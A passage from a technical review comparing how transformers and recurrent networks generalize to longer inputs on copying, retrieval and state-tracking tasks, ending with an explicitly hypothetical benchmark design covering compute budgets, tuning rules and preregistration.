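In its best run, the transformer now copied strings of up to 500 symbols perfectly after training on at most 40, and its mean score over seeds was 92.7%. Its best score on sorting dropped from 91.9% to 40.4%, probably because the causal mask makes the order of the input matter. Changing only the output format reversed two of the study's most striking results about transformers. A benchmark that includes copying should let models read their own output, as language models do in use.

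The recurrent networks fail here despite having enough memory to hold the string. A simple RNN with 256 units of 32 bits each has 8,192 bits of state, and a string of 500 binary symbols needs only 500. The network never learns a way to store and read the string that works beyond the training lengths. Capacity starts to matter with much longer strings, larger alphabets or lower precision. On tasks such as this one, more state alone may not help the recurrent model.

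Retrieval again differs from state tracking. As a control, Madan and colleagues included a search task with more distractors in the test than in training, such as finding a red L among red Ts and green Ls. Step-by-step local viewing was neither necessary nor helpful for this task. In the grammar tests by Bouhadjar and colleagues, gates that can forget quickly helped the recurrent models with recall, but attention still performed better.

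Hybrid models are designed to combine the strengths of attention and recurrence. Bouhadjar and colleagues mention recent designs that add a sliding window of attention to a recurrent state. A 512-token window gives exact access to the last 512 tokens, but the state must store any information from older ones. If the answer is inside the window in every test item, a hybrid will look as good as a full transformer. Test items should therefore vary the distance between the question and the stored item, including distances longer than the window. Adding attention also doesn't fix a recurrence that can't swap two numbers, so hybrids need separate tests of retrieval and state tracking.

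### How well theory predicts the winner

The Chomsky hierarchy implies definite predictions for three of the five architectures tested by Delétang and colleagues. A simple RNN should solve only the four finite-state tasks, a Stack-RNN should also solve the four stack tasks, and a Tape-RNN should solve all 15. That gives 45 predictions, 27 of success and 18 of failure.

| | Correct by best run | Correct by mean over seeds |
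|---|---|---|
| 27 predicted successes | 22 | 16 |
| 18 predicted failures | 18 | 18 |

Every predicted failure occurred, but the predicted successes were less reliable, especially for the Tape-RNN, which solved only 6 of its 15 tasks on average. The predictions came from a theory of what a machine can compute, which doesn't address whether the machine will learn to do so in training.

The hierarchy doesn't fit transformers, since the same model can sort strings and fail at parity. A better guide is C-RASP, the small programming language behind the predictions that Veitsman and colleagues tested. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, then add and compare these counts. If a program exists for a task, the theory predicts that transformers can generalize to longer strings. A program can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s by comparing two counts, but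 no program exists for parity.

The theory agrees with FLaRe's results on these two tasks and on strings that start with 1, but it does worse on strings that repeat 01. It predicts success on them because a program can check that at every position the number of 0s so far equals the number of 1s or exceeds it by one, and that the two are equal at the end. Yet FLaRe's transformers had a mean score of 72% and a best score of 86%. Balanced brackets of one type have a similar program, but only one of 135 transformer runs passed Altabaa and colleagues' tests on them. FLaRe's narrow model and sinusoidal encoding may explain part of its result, but for transformers too, a predicted success is less reliable than a predicted failure.

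The same theory predicts that a transformer trained to copy strings with repeated symbols will not be able to copy longer ones, but the one-token-at-a-time transformer did so at more than ten times its training length. Delétang and colleagues suspect that their model succeeded because it used a relative positional encoding. The theory covers only transformers with absolute encodings or none.

The two 2026 theories don't cover recurrent networks. Zhu and Chiang use the fraction of a transformer's weight settings that solve a task, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives bounds on generalization. Both can help predict which tasks will be hard for a transformer, but not whether an LSTM would do better. Predicting that would require calculating Zhu and Chiang's fraction for both architectures on the same task.

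## A worked benchmark design

The following invented benchmark tests the claim that an LSTM is more robust to length than a standard transformer. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are only one reasonable set of choices.

For the LSTM, theory and earlier results predict a win on one kind of task and a loss on another, so a surprising result would be easy to recognize. A newer recurrent model, such as the one in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), would be more topical. That model passes each token's final state on to the next token, and two versions trained on at most 40 bits computed parity perfectly at 256 bits in every seed. But it also keeps a parallel encoder like a transformer's, so it isn't clear how it should compare with a transformer on retrieval.

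The third architecture is a recurrent-depth transformer, included to show whether repeating a block in depth helps as much as carrying a state from token to token. It applies one block eight times in training. In the length tests, the number of iterations grows in proportion to input length, so an input four times as long as the longest training input gets 32 iterations.

### Three tasks

| | Tracking five objects | Retrieval | New combinations |
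|---|---|---|---|
| Expected winner | LSTM | Standard transformer | None |
| Training | 1–32 moves | 2–32 pairs | 1–8 functions, using 540 of the 900 possible neighbor pairs |
| Shifted validation | 33–64 moves | 33–64 pairs | 2–8 functions, using 180 other neighbor pairs |
| Hidden test | 128, 256 and 512 moves | 128, 256 and 512 pairs | 2–8 functions, using the last 180 neighbor pairs |
| Example | ABCDE, swap boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3 → CEBDA | f 7, q 2, c 9, then q → 2 | 011, then f, then g → 000 |
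| Chance | 1/120, or 0.8% | 1 divided by the number of pairs (0.8% for 128) | 1/8, or 12.5% |

The tracking task follows a protocol from *PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), with at most 32 moves in training, up to 512 in the test, and 1,024 test sequences per length. Each move either swaps two of five boxes or changes nothing. The model outputs the arrangement after every move, as in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), but only the final arrangement counts toward the score. A model that tracked only whether the number of swaps was odd or even could rule out half of the 120 arrangements and score 1.7% by guessing among the rest, so a score slightly above chance is little evidence that a model tracks the full arrangement.

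*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports results for the same three families on a related task, in which tokens also reorder five objects. Its LSTM was exact on 99.9% of strings at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000, while no transformer was exact on any string of length 100 or more. However, its ordinary transformers scored at most 14.4% at length 40, which was within the training range, so their failure on longer strings is little evidence of which rule they tend to learn. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) found this kind of task harder to train and more sensitive to the seed than parity. Supplying the arrangement after every move should help all three architectures fit the training data.

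In the retrieval task, the input lists key-value pairs, then repeats one key, and the model must return its value. The keys and values in an item are all different, and the generator draws them from the same 1,024 keys and 1,024 values at every length, so longer items contain no new symbols. A model that ignores the keys can still guess one of the listed values. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, point out that this gives higher baseline accuracy than guessing among all possible values.

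Two more studies support the prediction that attention will win here. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), full attention averaged at least 99.9% in every setting, while a gated recurrent model needed a larger state as the number of pairs grew. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found a similar gap in language models, especially when a phrase repeated one from at least 512 tokens earlier. Neither experiment tested an LSTM, so the prediction for the LSTM relies on its also having a fixed-size state.

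The task with new combinations builds on *Memorize or generalize?* (2018). Each of 30 functions is a random permutation of the eight three-bit strings, and the model must apply a chain of functions to a starting string. Each function can be directly followed by 18 of the functions in training, 6 others in validation and the remaining 6 in the hidden test. For example, f and g may each occur in many training chains, but g never directly follows f there. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) made a similar split in *CTL++*, and transformer variants that had solved the older version of the task failed on it.

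The starting string comes before the functions in half of the items and after them in the other half. If it always came first, the LSTM could apply each function as it read it, which would favor recurrence. If it always came last, the LSTM would have to store the whole chain of functions. Anyone can work out the hidden pairs by elimination, so the organizers must train every model themselves on one fixed training file.

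### Sizes and cost

In the parameter-matched regime, every model has about 10 million weights. The standard transformer has 12 layers of width 264, the LSTM has one layer of width 1,118, and the recurrent-depth transformer has a single block of width 912. In the compute-matched regime, all three use the same number of training operations, so the recurrent-depth transformer's block shrinks to width 324 and has about 1.3 million weights.

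The standard transformer and the LSTM stay the same size in both regimes, because both use each weight once per token and attention adds only about 2% to the compute on inputs this short. Their second set of runs therefore repeats the whole search with new seeds. This helps show how much the result depends on a lucky search, which ten final runs that share one configuration can't show.

Each combination of task, architecture and regime gets 32 tuning trials and 10 final runs with fresh seeds, which makes

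$$3 \times 3 \times 2 \times (32 + 10) = 756$$

runs. With 10 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, the $6ND$ rule gives $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per run and about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ in all. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, that takes 126 GPU-hours.

This estimate is too low for the recurrent-depth transformer in the parameter-matched regime, which uses its weights eight times per token. Its 126 runs cost as much as 1,008 ordinary ones, so the total becomes

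$$(630 + 126 \times 8) \times 6 \times 10^{16} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{19}$$

or 273 GPU-hours. One iteration per move might suit the tracking task better, since in *The Lagrangian Brain* it raised the looped transformer's score at length 40 to 68.2%. Longer sequences contain more tokens and also get more iterations, so the model would use each weight about 22 times per training token on average, and the total would rise to about 370 GPU-hours.

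A GPU may also fall well short of $10^{14}$ operations per second on an LSTM, whose steps must run one after another. At a tenth of that speed, the 252 LSTM runs would take 420 hours instead of 42. The organizers should time a few runs of each architecture before setting a budget.

### Tuning rules

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, already has detailed tuning rules. It keeps the models fixed and compares the algorithms that train them, the reverse of an architecture comparison. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants submit one search space for all tasks, and the organizers try five configurations from it on each task. They do this five times with different seeds and take the median of the best result from each round. Under self-tuning, entrants get no outside search, and any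 tuning their algorithm does counts toward its training time.

The example benchmark borrows AlgoPerf's single search space, which stops designers from narrowing the ranges to suit a task. It uses more trials than AlgoPerf because OOD scores vary a lot between runs, but it repeats the search only once. Five repetitions would be better but would take much more compute. AlgoPerf's competition needed about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

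For all three architectures, the search samples the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale and uses the same ranges for batch size, weight decay and warmup. For the two transformers, it also samples one of five positional encodings: none, rotary, ALiBi, randomized positions or a relative encoding. For the LSTM, it instead samples the number of layers, from one to four, and adjusts the width to keep the parameter count constant.

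These ranges should be wide because both learning rate and positional encoding can affect the results. When Boesch and Wee raised the learning rate of one recurrent model to 0.003, its recall accuracy rose from 51.8% to 87.0%. Leaving out the positional encoding helps on some tasks, but *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer without it did worse than one with rotary encoding on a tracking task much like this one. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of its range, the paper should report that the model may be undertuned.

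The first of each architecture's 32 trials uses its default settings, and the other 31 use randomly drawn settings. The default trials show how the comparison would have looked without tuning.

### What the organizers fix in advance

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The LSTM succeeds more often on tracking, and the standard transformer succeeds more often on retrieval. The third task has no predicted winner. |
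| Success | A run scores at least 90% exact match on the main hidden test, which uses 128 moves, 128 pairs or the new function pairs. |
| Smallest difference of interest | 50 percentage points in the success rate, or 5 runs out of 10. |
| Search ranges | The ranges above, with 1 billion training tokens for every run. |
| Selection | Among trials with at least 95% ID accuracy, the organizers take the one with the best shifted-validation accuracy at its final checkpoint. If no trial reaches 95%, they take the one with the best ID accuracy. |
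| Exclusions | None. A run that diverges counts as a failure. The organizers repeat a run only after a hardware fault, with the same seed. |
| Analysis | Fisher's exact test compares the LSTM with the standard transformer on each task in each regime. The larger of the two p-values counts for the task, and Holm's method corrects for three tasks. |

Taking the larger p-value needs no extra correction, because the claim requires an advantage under both regimes. With ten runs per architecture, 10 successes against 4 give a p-value of 0.011, which passes Holm's strictest threshold of 0.0167. 9 successes against 3 give 0.020, which passes only if another task has already passed with a smaller p-value. A gap of 5 runs is usually too small to confirm, so the organizers would have to call it unresolved. But if both architectures succeed in all ten runs, each success rate is probably above 69%, which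 would rule out a gap of 50 points.

The organizers also report how many runs fitted the training data. If fewer than 8 of an architecture's 10 final runs reach 95% in-distribution accuracy, the organizers can compare how reliably the systems work but can't say which rule the architecture tends to learn.

Publishing a time-stamped plan like this before a study is called preregistration, which is common in medicine and psychology but still unusual in machine learning. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) suggest that NLP researchers register their hypotheses, variables, settings, data splits and analysis. Settings such as the learning rate are hard to register because nobody knows the best values before the search. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that researchers can register the tuning method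 instead, as in the table.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering in two stages. Before any training, the organizers would register everything in the table. After the search but before opening the hidden test, they would add the chosen configurations, the final seeds and any changes to the plan.

Hofman and colleagues tried their form with six doctoral students. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. A written promise may therefore not be enough, but software can enforce parts of it. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the experiment command will not start unless the protocol file exactly matches the committed version. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) keeps test data sealed until after the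 freeze and stops the analysis if a script has changed.

Teams will still find mistakes in their plans. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) leaves frozen plans unedited, records corrections beside them, and labels later analyses as post hoc. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, so a failed one is hard to leave out. Neither practice stops a dishonest team from registering a study it has already run, a limit that van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

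Registration also doesn't prevent journals from preferring papers in which the new architecture wins. Reviewing the plan before any results exist would help, and NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes a trial of this approach in machine learning.

Finally, the organizers can describe the shifts on a GenBench evaluation card, a short standard summary proposed in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). The card records why the researchers ran the test, what kind of generalization it covers, what kind of shift it uses, where the shift comes from, and at which stage it occurs. In this benchmark, a generator produces the shift, which changes the inputs between training and test but not the rule for the right answer. The card has no heading for tuning budgets or seeds, so the organizers still need the registered plan.

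### What each outcome would allow

| Where the recurrent model is ahead | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Under both regimes, on tracking and retrieval | At this size, the tuned LSTM is more robust to length than the tuned standard transformer on both kinds of task. |
| Under parameter matching only | For the recurrent-depth transformer, the design saves weights but gives no advantage at equal training compute. For the LSTM, whose size is the same in both regimes, the result may be due to a lucky search and needs repeating. |
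| Before tuning only | The model's default settings suit the task better. There is no evidence that its architecture generalizes better. |
| On one task only | The claim holds for that task and has to name it. |
| In the best seed only | Training can find a solution that generalizes, but there is no evidence that it finds one more often than the transformer does. |

The LSTM should win on tracking and lose on retrieval. That result would support the claim that the LSTM is more robust to length when it has to track a state, but contradict the claim that it is more robust to length in general. A win on new combinations alone would not be evidence about length, because the test chains for that task are no longer than the training chains.

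Tuning can reverse a ranking of training algorithms, as with Melis and colleagues' recurrent networks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 configurations of each of several training algorithms on AlgoPerf's nine tasks. With one configuration for all tasks, NAdamW had a slightly higher speed score than Muon (0.989 to 0.927). With the best configuration for each task, Muon scored well above NAdamW (1.973 to 1.509).

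The main comparison by Wang and colleagues wouldn't fit any row of the table. They report 95.5% at 512 moves, against 55.7% for the model from *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. But they fine-tuned a pretrained model and took the other score from a paper whose model was trained from scratch, so the gap can't be attributed to the architecture.

Even a clear win may not come from the feature a model is named for, as with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, the second-placed entry was supposed to add a slow-moving average to the common optimizer AdamW. It phased this average in over 500,000 steps, but the longest task had only about 113,000, so the entry was in effect well-tuned AdamW. An ablation can catch such cases. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* reports that accuracy on parity and swap tracking fell to chance when the link from one token's state to the next was removed,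 which is good evidence that the link was responsible for the model's accuracy on these tasks.

### With a tenth of the budget

A laboratory with about 27 GPU-hours should first drop the recurrent-depth transformer, which accounts for 69% of the corrected total of GPU-hours. The laboratory then can't tell whether repeating a block in depth would work as well as an LSTM. The remaining runs take 84 GPU-hours. Dropping the second regime as well halves that to 42, but removes the check on how much the result depends on a lucky search.

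Dropping the task with new combinations leaves 168 runs and 28 GPU-hours, close to the target, but the laboratory can then make no claim about shifts other than length. It should keep retrieval, because the only other remaining task suits the LSTM.

If that still takes too much compute, the laboratory can shorten the tuning trials. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* suggests that many shorter experiments may tune a model more effectively, with the longest runs saved for the end. Trials a quarter as long would reduce the compute to 12 GPU-hours. Short trials are riskier for OOD scores, which on COGS kept rising long after ID accuracy had reached its ceiling. They might select the wrong settings, and the laboratory could then no longer claim to have compared the architectures near their best settings.

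Cutting the final seeds from ten to five would remove only 20 of the 168 runs, but with two tasks, only a split of 5 successes to 0 would then pass Holm's stricter threshold.
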